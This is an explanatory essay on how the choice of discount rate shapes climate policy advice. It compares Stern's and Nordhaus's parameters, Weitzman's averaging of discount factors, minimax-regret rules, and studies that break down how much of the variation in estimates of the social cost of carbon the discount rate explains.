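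Taking the discount rate from the bond market can lead an analyst to parameters close to Stern's. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) follows the US Environmental Protection Agency in calibrating to a near-term risk-free rate of 2 percent. This method also uses evidence on how uncertain growth is and how interest rates change over longer horizons, which helps to estimate δ and η separately. With forecasts of global growth, it gives a δ of 0.20 percent and an η of 1.24, not far from the 0.1 percent and 1 that Stern's team chose on ethical grounds.

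The method accounts for risk without adding a separate risk premium. The model behind the 2025 estimates simulates many possible futures and gives each its own discount rate, which is higher where consumption grows faster, so it discounts benefits more heavily in rich futures than in poor ones. A 2 percent rate of this kind and Nordhaus's 5.5 percent both rely on market evidence, yet they differ by 3.5 percentage points, while the 2 percent rate is only 0.6 points above Stern's 1.4 percent. Calling an approach "descriptive" therefore leaves much of the numerical disagreement unresolved.

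### What the 2023 version assumes and finds

Nordhaus lowered his discount rate over time. In the 2023 working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus reduced δ from 1.5 percent in the 2016 version to 1 percent and raised η from 1.45 to 1.5. The resulting discount rate starts at 4.5 percent in 2020 and falls to 3.4 percent by 2100. It averages 3.9 percent over that period, compared with 4.2 percent in the 2016 version.

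They made the change because market interest rates had fallen, not because they had new views about the moral importance of future people. This fits the opportunity-cost argument, since emission cuts compare better when other investments earn less. A fall in interest rates would be a strange reason to change δ if δ were meant as an ethical judgement about the wellbeing of later generations.

The article that followed in 2024 also starts at 4.5 percent but gets there by correcting the Ramsey equation for uncertain growth and for risk:

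r(t) = δ + ηg − ½η²σ²t + βπ

At the start, δ + ηg equals the risk-free return of 2 percent. In the last term, π is the extra return on risky investment in the economy as a whole, which Barrage and Nordhaus set at 5 percent, and β measures how much climate investments share that risk. β is 0 if their risks are unrelated to the economy's and 1 if they are as exposed as the average investment. Barrage and Nordhaus choose 0.5, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the discount rate.

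In the growth correction, σ is the standard deviation of the average growth rate, which they set at one percentage point, and t is the number of years. If η were 1, this correction would lower the average rate over a century by half a percentage point.

More than half of the starting rate is therefore a reward for risk. The ethical settings, δ and η, can together account for only the other 2 percent. With growth of 2 percent, an η of 1 would account for all of it, so δ would have to be zero.

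The starting discount rate would be 2 percent with a β of 0 and 7 percent with a β of 1. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for estimating β. An error in β could change the policy advice considerably, because in their runs with constant discount rates, the social cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 is more than three times as high at 2 percent as at 4 percent.

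With Barrage and Nordhaus's standard settings, the best policy limits warming to 2.6 °C in 2100, compared with 3.6 °C if present policies continue. It cuts emissions of carbon dioxide and other controllable greenhouse gases by 39 percent by 2050 and by 84 percent by 2100, relative to a world without controls. The carbon price reaches $115 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2050. These figures assume that every country takes part from 2025 and charges the same carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic. The 2023 version favours stronger action than its predecessor partly because it uses a lower discount rate, but also because the estimated damage from a given amount of warming almost doubled.

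Under Barrage and Nordhaus's standard settings, the best path is worth about $120 trillion more than present policies in present value, slightly less than a year of world output. Keeping warming below 2 °C is worth $107 trillion more. The difference of about $12 trillion between the two is only 0.2 percent of the present value of the world's consumption. Barrage and Nordhaus find that the 2 °C target passes their cost-benefit test at a constant discount rate of 2 percent, or if damage is about three times as large as they assume.

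## The view that no single discount rate should decide

Stern and Nordhaus each had to defend one discount rate against people with good reasons to prefer another. Some economists and philosophers think it is a mistake to base the decision on any single rate. An analyst could average the candidates, or keep the whole range and look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. A more radical proposal is to stop discounting climate damage and value its effects directly.

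### Average the factors, not the rates

Suppose a government thinks that the right discount rate is either 1 percent or 7 percent, with equal probability. The obvious compromise is 4 percent. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, which shares its title with Nordhaus's review, explained why this is wrong. A decision depends on what future goods are worth today, so the government should average the discount factors and then find the single rate that would produce that average:

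r(t) = −ln(Σ pᵢ e^(−rᵢt)) / t

Here pᵢ is the probability that the rate rᵢ is right. For $1,000 worth of goods, the results are:

| Years until the goods arrive | Value today at 1% | Value today at 7% | Average value | Effective discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905 | $497 | $701 | 3.6% |
| 50 | $607 | $30 | $318 | 2.3% |
| 100 | $368 | $0.91 | $184 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $135 | under 1 cent | $68 | 1.35% |

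At a constant 4 percent, the goods arriving in a century would be worth only $18 today.

The effective rate falls over time because compounding leaves almost nothing of the value in the 7 percent case. After a century, nearly all of the average comes from the 1 percent case, so with even odds the average is about half the value in that case. This halving is equivalent to adding 0.7 percentage points to the 1 percent rate over 100 years, but only 0.35 points over 200 years. The effective rate therefore approaches the lowest candidate rate, even if that rate is unlikely to be right. If the 1 percent rate had only a one in ten chance of being right, the effective rate over 200 years would still be only 2.2 percent.

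Weitzman combined a conventional rate of 6 percent with Stern's 1.4 percent to get an effective rate of about 2 percent over a century. He thought 2 to 4 percent was a reasonable range for that horizon, and that it justified more urgency than Stern's critics wanted but less than Stern wanted.

Weitzman applied the same arithmetic to risk. Safe assets earned about 1 percent and shares about 7 percent. Most climate-economy models make damage proportional to output, which implies that emission cuts share the full risk of the economy and should earn 7 percent. He objected that damage to farmland, coasts and ecosystems may have little to do with progress in computing or pharmaceuticals. When he gave the discount factors for the two returns equal weight (a β of 0.5), the effective rate over a century was 1.7 percent, as in the table. Barrage and Nordhaus also use a β of 0.5, but they apply it to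 rates instead of factors, adding half the risk premium to the rate itself, and so start at 4.5 percent.

Averaging present values is also a choice. Greaves reports that the economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that a government could just as well average future values. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.72 at 1 percent and to $1,097 at 7 percent. The average is about $550, equivalent to growth of 6.3 percent a year, and over longer periods the effective rate rises towards 7 percent. Neither method follows in general from the more basic aim of maximising expected wellbeing. According to Greaves, economists who started from that aim widely agree that something like Weitzman's falling rate is correct, though they differ on why and under what conditions. Much of this later work deals only with uncertainty about facts.

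A falling rate can also make a planner's decisions inconsistent over time. In the 1-or-7-percent example, a planner today would approve a project that costs $1 in 100 years and returns $1.25 ten years after that, because the effective rate for that distant decade is only about 1 percent a year. A planner who is still equally unsure at that date would apply the ten-year rate of 3.6 percent, demand at least $1.43, and cancel the project. Cancelling makes sense if the planner has learned that returns are high. But if the uncertainty is about ethics, a century of economic data may not reduce it.

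### Insurance against catastrophe

Weitzman thought the discount rate could matter less than the small chance of a disaster. If warming is moderate, other investments can compensate later generations, for instance by paying for sea walls and air conditioning. He found it hard to imagine what investment could make up for 6 °C of warming and the mass extinctions that would follow. He put the chance of such warming within a century at very roughly 3 percent, and higher after that, based on the 2007 projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. He therefore saw climate policy mainly as insurance, and less as a way to even out consumption between generations.

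A small risk of catastrophe can greatly lower the discount rate. If δ is zero, η is 2 and growth is 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent. After a century people are 7.4 times as rich, and an extra unit of goods is worth a fifty-fifth of what it is worth today. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that a catastrophe leaves people with a tenth of today's consumption. An extra unit would then be worth 100 times as much as today. Multiplied by its probability, this adds 1 to the expected value, while the prosperous future adds only 0.02. A unit that arrives in either future is therefore worth about as much as a unit today, so the discount rate is roughly zero.

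Weitzman went further, arguing that nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are because rare events leave little data. If an analyst has to estimate both the average and the spread of growth from limited data, the distribution has a "thick tail", meaning that as outcomes get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of extra consumption rises. The expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption then has no upper limit. Weitzman concluded that this effect could in principle outweigh discounting, and that anyone who models only the likely outcomes should have to justify ignoring the tail.

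An unlimited value is no use for setting a budget, because it would justify almost any sacrifice. To get a finite answer, an analyst has to limit either how bad a catastrophe can be or how much avoiding it is worth, and the second limit is an ethical judgement at least as important as the choice of δ. Nordhaus defends the thinner tails that economists normally assume. Data cannot easily settle this disagreement because it concerns events that have never happened.

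Despite his insurance argument, Weitzman recommended raising emission cuts steadily over a decade or two rather than adopting Stern's programme of immediate deep cuts. Meanwhile, governments would spend serious money on detecting runaway warming early and on emergency measures, such as putting particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. They could then decide whether to make drastic cuts with better information. He accepted that if runaway warming would be detected too late to act on, this plan would fail and drastic cuts should start immediately.

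### The policy with the smallest worst regret

Weitzman's average requires a probability for every candidate rate. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, avoid this with a decision rule called minimax regret. A policy's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best policy, both calculated at the correct rate. The rule selects the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Their results for one French climate model, IPSL, illustrate the rule. The figures are present values in the model's own units of cost.

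| | Regret if 1% is right | Regret if 7% is right | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy designed for 1% | 0 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Policy designed for 7% | 4.697 | 0 | 4.697 |

Between these two, the rule selects the policy designed for 1 percent. If 7 percent is right, that policy spends too much on emission cuts, but the loss is small compared with the damage from doing too little if 1 percent is right. A policy designed for 2 percent does better still, with regrets of 0.224 and 0.140.

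The full study covers six climate models and seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent. DeCanio and colleagues found the best policy for each of the 42 combinations, added the option of no emission cuts, and calculated the regret of all 43 policies in all 42 cases. They repeated this for nine pairs of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. Each time, the rule selected a policy designed for a 2 percent discount rate, and in seven of the nine, the selected policy kept peak warming below 2 °C. Under the middle assumptions, the selected policy's largest regret is 0.27, compared with 44 for making no cuts.

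DeCanio and colleagues argue against settling on a single discount rate, yet they describe the result as a new reason to use a rate of about 2 percent. That figure depends heavily on the range they start with. Using the regrets they publish for the IPSL model, a reader can repeat the selection with other ranges:

| Rates considered | Rate for which the selected policy is designed | Its worst regret |
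|---|---|---|
| 1% to 7% | 2% | 0.224 |
| 1% to 4% | 2% | 0.224 |
| 2% to 7% | 3% | 0.076 |
| 3% to 7% | 4% | 0.028 |

Lowering the top of the range from 7 to 4 percent does not change the chosen rate, but each percentage point added to the bottom raises it by a point. DeCanio and colleagues stopped at 1 percent partly because their optimisation has no solution at zero. The choice also depends on the decision rule. A planner who minimised the worst total cost instead of the worst regret would choose the policy designed for 1 percent, because costs are by far the largest at that rate. A planner who took the middle of the range would use 4 percent.

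### Regret when the uncertainty is about facts

Minimax regret is easier to defend when the uncertainty is about how the world works. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 model structures by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two assumptions about removing carbon dioxide from the air, and five estimates of damage. They found the best policy for each structure and tested it in all 100.

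The policy with the smallest maximum regret brings carbon dioxide emissions to zero in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that does best when all 100 structures are treated as equally likely. The date is earlier because emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon more than the ideal amount causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting too little by the same amount. The largest regrets arise where warming permanently slows economic growth.

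Rennels and colleagues did not treat the discount rate as an uncertainty. They used a δ of 0.5 percent and an η of 1, then repeated the analysis with a δ of 1 percent and an η of 1.5. With growth of 2 percent, this raises the discount rate from 2.5 to 4 percent. Their main findings held, although the best policies for individual models generally became less strict. They did not test a lower rate, and they suspect that a high enough rate would weaken the result. Since 4 percent is well below the 5.5 percent that Nordhaus used in 2007, the test covers only part of the dispute.

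In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) criticises "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. His examples are two American reports from 2025. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine stressed the harm from warming and did not discuss the cost of cutting emissions. The Department of Energy published a report by five dissenting scientists who stressed that cost and played down the harm. Manski wants analysts to quantify both the harm and the cost and be open about uncertainty, including by considering a range of discount rates. This would improve a debate in which each side counts only half the effects. But Stern and Nordhaus still disagreed even though both had quantified costs and benefits and published their assumptions.

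### Ethical opinions are not measurements

The main objection to averaging is that it treats a disagreement about values as ignorance of a fact. The average of two different thermometer readings from the same room may be a good estimate of the true temperature. But two people who disagree about how much a death in 2126 matters may agree on every fact, and it is far from clear that the average of their views estimates anything.

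*Harnessing uncertainty*, a Shaping Tomorrow's World blog post about Weitzman's method, represents 200 experts' answers on the rate of pure time preference (δ) as a 65 percent chance that δ is zero and a 35 percent chance that it is 3.15 percent. Averaging the corresponding discount factors gives an effective δ of about 0.4 percent over a century, which neither group supports. The 65 percent is the share of experts who hold a view, which is different from the probability that the view is true.

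How an analyst interprets such answers also affects the result. *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2015) re-examines a survey in which Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists for their preferred discount rate. If the economists were forecasting future rates, the effective rate falls only slowly over time, because each additional answer reduces the uncertainty. It can fall quickly if they were expressing ethical views, because more answers do not narrow the disagreement. Freeman and Groom found that the ethical interpretation triples the social cost of carbon.

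Averaging has a philosophical defence, since people can be unsure about ethics as well as facts. A minister who thinks that δ should probably be zero might reasonably give some weight to a higher value. Greaves describes a recent literature that treats moral uncertainty in this way. She also notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow and his co-authors insisted in 2014 that ethical and factual uncertainty need different methods, but neither argued for this nor proposed a method for ethical uncertainty. The defence applies to a minister who averages over her own doubts, but it doesn't justify using the share of economists who hold a view as the probability that it is true.

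DeCanio and colleagues instead reply that what the public wants is a question of fact, and a planner who wants to serve the public may not know the answer. They concede that minimax regret is harder to justify when the public's views are known but sharply divided, and that some people would then prefer to treat policy as a political contest. They still recommend it as a compromise because it limits how bad the policy can be from anyone's point of view.

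This compromise requires a common unit for comparing one group's regret with another's, and the choice of unit can reverse the result. DeCanio and colleagues measure regret in present value. A dollar of goods today is equivalent to $1,097 of goods in 2126 for someone who discounts at 7 percent, but only $2.72 for someone who discounts at 1 percent. If an analyst instead measures the regrets in the two-policy table in goods of 2126, the worst regret is 310 for the policy designed for 1 percent and 13 for the policy designed for 7 percent, so the rule selects the opposite policy. Gollier's puzzle also arises from the choice of unit. Expected wellbeing provides a common scale when the uncertainty is about facts, but people who disagree about how much future wellbeing counts do not share such a scale.

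Present value is a reasonable unit if the aim is a compromise among people alive today, who will pay for the first emissions cuts. People in 2126 have no part in that compromise. The unit, the range and the decision rule are therefore all value choices. Each group can still use the regrets to see what it would lose, by its own standards, if it accepted another group's policy.

### Valuing the effects without a discount rate

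The philosopher Christian Tarsney wants to abandon the discount rate for climate policy rather than set it to zero. He accepts that extra goods matter less to richer people and that there may be limits to what a generation has to sacrifice, but he thinks the number of years is a poor measure of either.

In one of his examples, a person today can send a unit of goods to someone living either 50 or 100 years from now. Both recipients are half as rich as the sender. With an η of 1 and no pure time preference, the unit is worth twice as much to either of them as to the sender. The equivalent discount rate is −1.4 percent a year for the nearer recipient and −0.7 percent for the more distant one. Compounded over their respective periods, both rates give the same factor of two, because the value depends on how poor the recipients are and not on when they live.

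Tarsney also argues that the worst effects of climate change do not become less important as people get richer. Over the past century, rich countries became willing to pay far more to protect wilderness and endangered species, even though their citizens had more of other goods. A death takes everything from one person instead of a little from everyone, and people generally pay more to avoid it as their incomes rise. A discount rate based on average consumption growth treats such losses like a slight drop in the supply of ordinary goods.

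Like Parfit, Tarsney would limit the present generation's sacrifice directly instead of discounting future wellbeing. He compares that generation to an American donor with a fixed budget, who should prefer preventing two cases of malaria in Ethiopia to one in Belize, even though Belize is closer. He adds that causing harm, as emissions do, is worse than failing to help. A country has a duty not to cause a famine abroad, even if it has no duty to relieve one.

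He proposes that analysts report separately on lost consumption, irreplaceable environmental losses, disease and displacement among the poor, deaths, and the risk of global catastrophe. He also proposes that they separate the costs of climate policy to rich people from the costs to poor people, and ask openly how much sacrifice the present generation owes.

An economist could try to fix the problem within the standard method by adjusting for changes in relative value. If the value of a forest rises by 2 percent a year relative to other goods, a 4 percent discount rate reduces its present value by only about 2 percent a year. Tarsney thinks a realistic analysis would need so many such corrections that the discount rate would no longer simplify it.

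His proposal also leaves Nordhaus's question about alternatives unanswered. A fund for hospitals might save more lives in 2126 than emission cuts of the same cost, and listing deaths separately from dollars does not show which is the better use of the money. Tarsney leaves such comparisons to decision-makers, without denying that they are possible. That is appropriate where the comparison is ethical, but it is a lot of work for an agency that assesses hundreds of regulations. Officials who weigh the categories case by case may also end up applying an implicit discount rate.

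## How much of the disagreement the discount rate explains

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about more than discounting. As Weitzman noted, Stern's team also assumed more damage from warming and cheaper emission cuts than most economists did. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from discounting, an analyst can change only the discounting in a model.

### Stern's settings in Nordhaus's model

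In his 2007 review, Nordhaus ran DICE with three pairs of δ and η. For each pair, the solver found the best emissions path and the carbon price that goes with it.

| Run | δ | η | Discount rate at 1.3% growth | Best carbon price in 2015, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's settings | 1.5% | 2 | 4.1% | $35 |
| Stern's settings | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $360 |
| Low δ with high η | 0.1% | 3 | 4.0% | $36 |

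Per ton of carbon dioxide, the prices are about $10, $98 and $10.

With Stern's discounting settings, Nordhaus's model gives a carbon price ten times higher, though its climate, damage and cost equations are unchanged. That price is slightly above Stern's own figure of just over $310 per ton of carbon, which applies to a path without new climate policy.

The third run keeps Stern's δ of 0.1 percent, yet its price is within a dollar of Nordhaus's, so the price depends on δ and η together. Someone who knows only that an analyst weights all generations' wellbeing equally cannot tell whether that analyst will recommend $36 or $360. δ still matters, because η had to rise to 3 to offset the change in it. The two prices would also diverge if growth turned out much slower than forecast.

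Nordhaus's review also cites two tests by other economists. Chris Hope, who built PAGE, reran it with Stern's discounting instead of more conventional settings, and the social cost of carbon rose from $43 to $364 per ton of carbon. Sergey Mityakov found that a similar change multiplies the present value of climate damage by 8 to 16.

Hope's figures are close to those from DICE. With conventional discounting, PAGE gives $43 and DICE gives $35. With Stern's discounting, they give $364 and $360. Some of the agreement is probably luck, because PAGE averages over many uncertain inputs while DICE uses best guesses. Still, switching models changes the result far less than switching discount rates.

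### One percent now for five percent later

Weitzman reduced the dispute to a single trade, in which the world gives up 1 percent of its output now to avoid losing 5 percent of its output a century from now. These are roughly Stern's figures for cost and damage. Since the economy grows, 5 percent of output in a century is a larger quantity of goods than 5 percent today, by a factor of e^(100g). Discounting then multiplies the value of those goods by e^(−100r). The ratio of benefit to cost is therefore

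B/C = 5 × e^(100(g − r))

By the Ramsey equation, the gap between r and g is

r − g = δ + (η − 1)g

With Stern's η of 1, growth drops out, as in Nordhaus's wrinkle example, and the gap is only 0.1 percentage points. For the critics, Weitzman used what he called a "trio of twos": a δ of 2 percent, an η of 2 and growth of 2 percent. The same formula gives the results for mixtures of the two positions:

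| Settings | δ | η | Growth | r − g | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Stern with the critics' η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.2 |
| Stern with the critics' η and growth | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 2.1% | 0.6 |
| Stern with the critics' δ | 2% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Critics | 2% | 2 | 2% | 4.0% | 0.09 |

The switching value, at which the recommendation flips, is a gap of 1.6 percentage points between r and g. An analyst whose ethical choices were Stern's δ and the critics' η would accept the trade if growth were 1.3 percent and reject it if growth were 2 percent, so the decision would depend on the growth forecast.

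In the same calculation, the disagreement about cost and damage matters much less than the one about discounting and growth. Weitzman wrote that most economists expected damage of 0 to 3 percent of output in a century, and he suspected that Stern's programme would cost at least twice the stated 1 percent. On Stern's discounting, paying 2 percent to avoid a 3 percent loss is still worthwhile, with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.4. On the critics' settings, damage would have to exceed 55 percent of output to justify giving up even 1 percent. Switching to the less favourable cost and damage figures divides Stern's ratio by about 3, while switching to the critics' discounting and growth forecast divides it by almost 50.

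Weitzman admitted that the exercise leaves out a great deal. It treats the damage as certain and ignores everything after the first century, including the continued warming that worried Stern's team. It also assumes that the cost of cutting emissions is a known share of output, so it can't show how beliefs about technology affect the timing of the cuts.

### Changing technology and climate assumptions as well

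Espagne, Perrissin Fabert and colleagues (2012) argue in *Disentangling the Stern/Nordhaus Controversy* that the debate focused too much on discounting. Using RESPONSE, a climate-economy model with the same basic structure as DICE and PAGE, they identified three assumptions on which Stern and Nordhaus differed: discounting, climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air), and how fast emission cuts become cheaper.

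The Nordhaus version uses a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, and the Stern version uses 4 °C. Both start from a price of $1,200 per ton of carbon dioxide for eliminating the last emissions. The cost of cuts then falls by 0.25 percent a year in the Nordhaus version and by 5.22 percent a year, or about 40 percent a decade, in the Stern version.

RESPONSE fixes η at 1, so Espagne and colleagues had to raise δ to 2.8 percent to reproduce Nordhaus's discount rate of 4.1 percent. The effect they attribute to pure time preference is therefore the effect of the whole discount rate, including the part that Nordhaus attributed to η.

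Three assumptions with two possible values each make eight combinations. Four of them show the role of discounting most clearly:

| Assumptions | Social cost of carbon in 2010, per ton of CO2 | Emission cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All Nordhaus's | $5 | 16% in 2010, rising to 25.5% in 2130 |
| Nordhaus's, with Stern's discounting | $36 | about half of emissions by 2130 |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's discounting | $7 | start in 2050, complete in 2090 |
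| All Stern's | $45 | start in 2020, complete in 2070 |

Discounting accounts for most of the difference in the social cost of carbon. Giving Nordhaus's version Stern's discount rate closes $31 of the $40 gap, and giving Stern's version Nordhaus's rate closes $38 of it. The gap may be somewhat too wide, since Espagne and colleagues note that their Nordhaus version gives results about half his actual recommendations.

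The emission cuts, by contrast, depend more on the pace of technical progress than on the discount rate. With rapid progress, the world eliminates its emissions before 2100 at either discount rate, and a higher rate mainly delays the start by about 30 years. With slow progress, it does not eliminate them by 2130, even at Stern's rate. Two analysts can therefore agree on the present cost of a ton of carbon dioxide and still recommend very different emissions paths, because a given carbon price justifies many more cuts when cuts are cheap. Espagne and colleagues conclude that countries negotiating over a carbon price should not focus too much on the discount rate.

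Disagreement about technology is also easier to resolve with evidence. In the 2023 version of DICE, Barrage and Nordhaus put the cost of eliminating the last emissions at $515 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2050, based on a comparison of detailed energy models. The older Nordhaus assumption in RESPONSE was $950 per ton, even in 2100.

### Why the RESPONSE study ranks other inputs as high

In the second part of their study, Espagne and colleagues varied six inputs, giving each five values, for a total of 15,625 runs. The inputs were growth, δ, climate sensitivity, damage severity, the speed of technical progress and the cost of the first emission cuts. They used linear regression to estimate how each input affects the social cost of carbon and the level of emission cuts at 13 dates between 2010 and 2130. They expressed these effects as elasticities, the percentage change in the result when an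 input rises by 1 percent from its average.

The elasticity of the social cost of carbon is around 1 with respect to climate sensitivity and around −0.7 with respect to δ, the rate of pure time preference. It is only −0.07 with respect to technical progress, while with respect to growth it rises to 1.4 by 2130. From 2050 on, technical progress and climate sensitivity both affect emission cuts more than δ does. Espagne and colleagues conclude that beliefs about growth, technical progress, damage and climate sensitivity are as important as beliefs about pure time preference.

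Elasticities are a poor measure of what divided Stern and Nordhaus, because they compare equal percentage changes in each input, and the two men differed much more on some inputs than on others. Their climate sensitivities differ by 1 °C, which is a quarter of the average across the 15,625 runs if the five values were evenly spaced. Their values of δ in RESPONSE differ by 2.7 points, almost twice the average. Multiplying these differences by the elasticities changes the social cost of carbon by about 25 percent of its average for climate sensitivity and about 130 percent for δ. The discount rate thus contributes roughly five times as much to their disagreement as climate sensitivity does. Both men assumed growth of 1.3 percent, so growth explains none of the difference between them, despite its high elasticity.

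The conclusion is more convincing as a description of uncertainty in general. The runs cover climate sensitivities from 2 to 6 °C, and moving across that range changes the social cost of carbon by about 100 percent of its average, not much less than the effect of δ. Someone unsure about all six inputs has good reason to worry about several of them as much as about discounting.

### The discount rate's share in recent estimates

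In recent estimates of the social cost of carbon, the discount rate explains from about a quarter to three quarters of the disagreement, depending largely on what else the researchers allow to vary.

*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* breaks down the increase in the estimated cost of a ton of carbon dioxide from $44 in the 2016 version of DICE to $185. A new climate model, new forecasts of population, growth and emissions, and a revised discounting method together add $15. New damage estimates add $21. Lowering the near-term discount rate from 3 to 2 percent adds the remaining $105, or 74 percent of the increase.

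The order of the steps exaggerates this share, because the lower rate comes last and multiplies a cost the other changes have already raised. Comparing ratios reduces the problem. The lower rate multiplies the cost by 2.3 and the earlier steps together multiply it by 1.8, so the discount rate's share is 58 percent.

In *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2025) tested a modified version of DICE with three discount rates, two estimates of damage and three temperature paths. If warming stabilises at 2 °C and damage follows the higher estimate, a ton of carbon dioxide costs $1,200 at a discount rate of about 2 percent, $510 at 2.4 percent and $93 at 4.3 percent. Switching to Nordhaus's damage estimate divides each cost by slightly more than 3. The choice of temperature path changes the cost by a factor of 2 at the lowest discount rate and 1.3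 at the highest.

If all 18 combinations count equally, the discount rate accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the logarithm of the cost. (On a log scale, a doubling from $50 counts the same as a doubling from $500.) This is a large share, but the researchers kept the rest of the model fixed.

Discounting explains a much smaller share of the disagreement when the models also differ. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. They calculated, again in logarithms, how much of the variation comes from differences in how the studies handled discounting, damage, climate and other features. Discounting is the largest single source, at 25 percent of the explained variance, or 29 percent including the separate effect of η. The choice of model and the treatment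 of uncertainty about models account for another 24 percent. Whether damage slows economic growth permanently or only lowers output in a given year accounts for 13 percent.

Moore and colleagues also asked the studies' authors what was wrong with the published estimates. The 48 who gave a full breakdown put the average published cost at $60 per ton of carbon dioxide and their own best estimate at $142. They attributed only $13 of the $82 difference to δ and η, and more of it to damage estimates and missing features such as tipping points. Some of those features also involve value choices. Giving extra weight to losses among poor people, for example, more than doubles the estimated cost on average.

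The economist Richard Tol studied an even larger set of estimates in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2025). He found that raising δ by one percentage point lowers the social cost of carbon by $112 per ton of carbon on average, and that raising η by 1 lowers it by $45. The assumption that warming slows economic growth raises it by $265. But δ, η and the year of publication together explain only about 10 percent of the variation between published estimates.

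Straight-line averages like these understate the effect of discounting in the Stern–Nordhaus case, because a change in δ has a larger effect when δ is already low. Tol also fitted a curve that allows for this. Moving from Nordhaus's 2007 settings to Stern's on that curve raises the cost by about $330 per ton of carbon, close to the $325 difference between the first two DICE runs. The two figures use different price years, so the match is only approximate.

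Discounting affects the highest estimates most. In a second analysis, based on 14,152 estimates from 446 papers, Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, calculated effects at different points in the distribution. Raising δ by one percentage point lowers the median estimate by $66 per ton of carbon and the 95th percentile by $329. High estimates usually depend on severe damage in the distant future, and a higher δ removes much of its present value. An extra loss of 1 percent of output at 2.5 °C of warming raises the median by $20 and the 95th percentile by $122. The effects of discounting and damage therefore reinforce each other, so they can't be fully separated into percentages. Hwang and Tol (2025), in *National social cost of carbon*, estimated the cost separately for 198 countries and also found it highly sensitive to both.

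These shares all concern the social cost of carbon, which adds up damage over centuries. Discounting has much less influence when a government fixes a limit on total emissions and looks only for the carbon price that will keep the world within it. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* finds that in this case the cost of cutting emissions is by far the largest source of variation in the price. The limit still reflects a judgement about how much the present generation should spend to protect later ones.

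## Whether using market rates avoids an ethical choice

The discount rate explains much of the difference between Stern's advice and Nordhaus's, so it matters whether both men chose it on ethical grounds or only Stern did. Nordhaus thought only Stern did, and wrote in his 2007 review that the rates philosophers or the British government find acceptable "are irrelevant to determining the appropriate discount rate". On this view, a modeller who copies market returns reports a fact and makes no moral judgement, just as a marine biologist, in Nordhaus's comparison, makes none when studying sea life.

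Market returns can be measured without making an ethical choice. US corporate capital earned 6.6 percent a year after inflation. But a government weighing damage in 2126 against costs today needs a reason to use that figure as its discount rate, and it is much less clear that the reason can be free of ethics.

### People who are missing from the market

Broome, in *Philosophy protects the climate*, argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman relied on an ethical theory without noticing it. His argument runs as follows:

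1. Interest rates reflect the preferences of people who lend and borrow today.
2. Climate policy also affects people who are not yet born, and they cannot lend or borrow today.
3. An economist who takes the value of future goods from interest rates assumes that preferences determine value, and that the preferences of people now alive are enough.
4. These are claims about what is good and whose interests count, so together they form an ethical theory.
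5. Even if preferences do determine value, it is wrong to count those of only some of the people affected. The theory is therefore a bad one for climate policy.

Broome compares the two economists to English speakers who think that everyone has an accent except them.

Someone could accept that Nordhaus relies on an ethical theory and still defend it. People save partly for their children, so later generations have some indirect influence on interest rates. But that influence is small and uneven. A saver in Ohio who leaves money to her grandchildren does nothing for a farmer in Bangladesh in 2150, and people with nothing to save cannot represent their descendants this way.

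A better reply is that no method, including Stern's, can consult people who do not exist yet, so their absence from the market doesn't show that 1.4 percent is right. An analyst has to decide how to represent them, and using the interest rate is one way of deciding.

In Scientific American, Broome adds that interest rates are poor evidence even of what living people think about the value of future wellbeing. The fruit market shows how much people like apples and oranges, and the relative value of an apple depends only on taste, whereas how much a future person's wellbeing counts is a matter of judgement. Someone who borrows at a high rate to pay for a holiday is impatient, but she probably doesn't believe that her own wellbeing will matter less when she is old.

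Broome's argument applies to interest rates as evidence of what people value. Nordhaus also uses them as evidence of what other investments earn, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whose preferences the rates reflect.

### Serving the public's preferences

In his review of Stern, Weitzman used the same example of apples and oranges to make the opposite point. He wrote that economists are supposed to know the difference between their own preferences for one fruit over the other and other people's. He thought Stern's team should at least have tried to infer society's discount rate from people's behaviour instead of imposing their own values. In a passage from *Climate Matters* (2012) quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The new John Broome book*, Broome says economists typically see their role this way. They want people's preferences to prevail, and they rely on market prices because prices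 reflect those preferences.

This worry is reasonable, as is Nordhaus's charge of "Government House" utilitarianism, because using Stern's values for δ and η in DICE multiplies the carbon price by ten.

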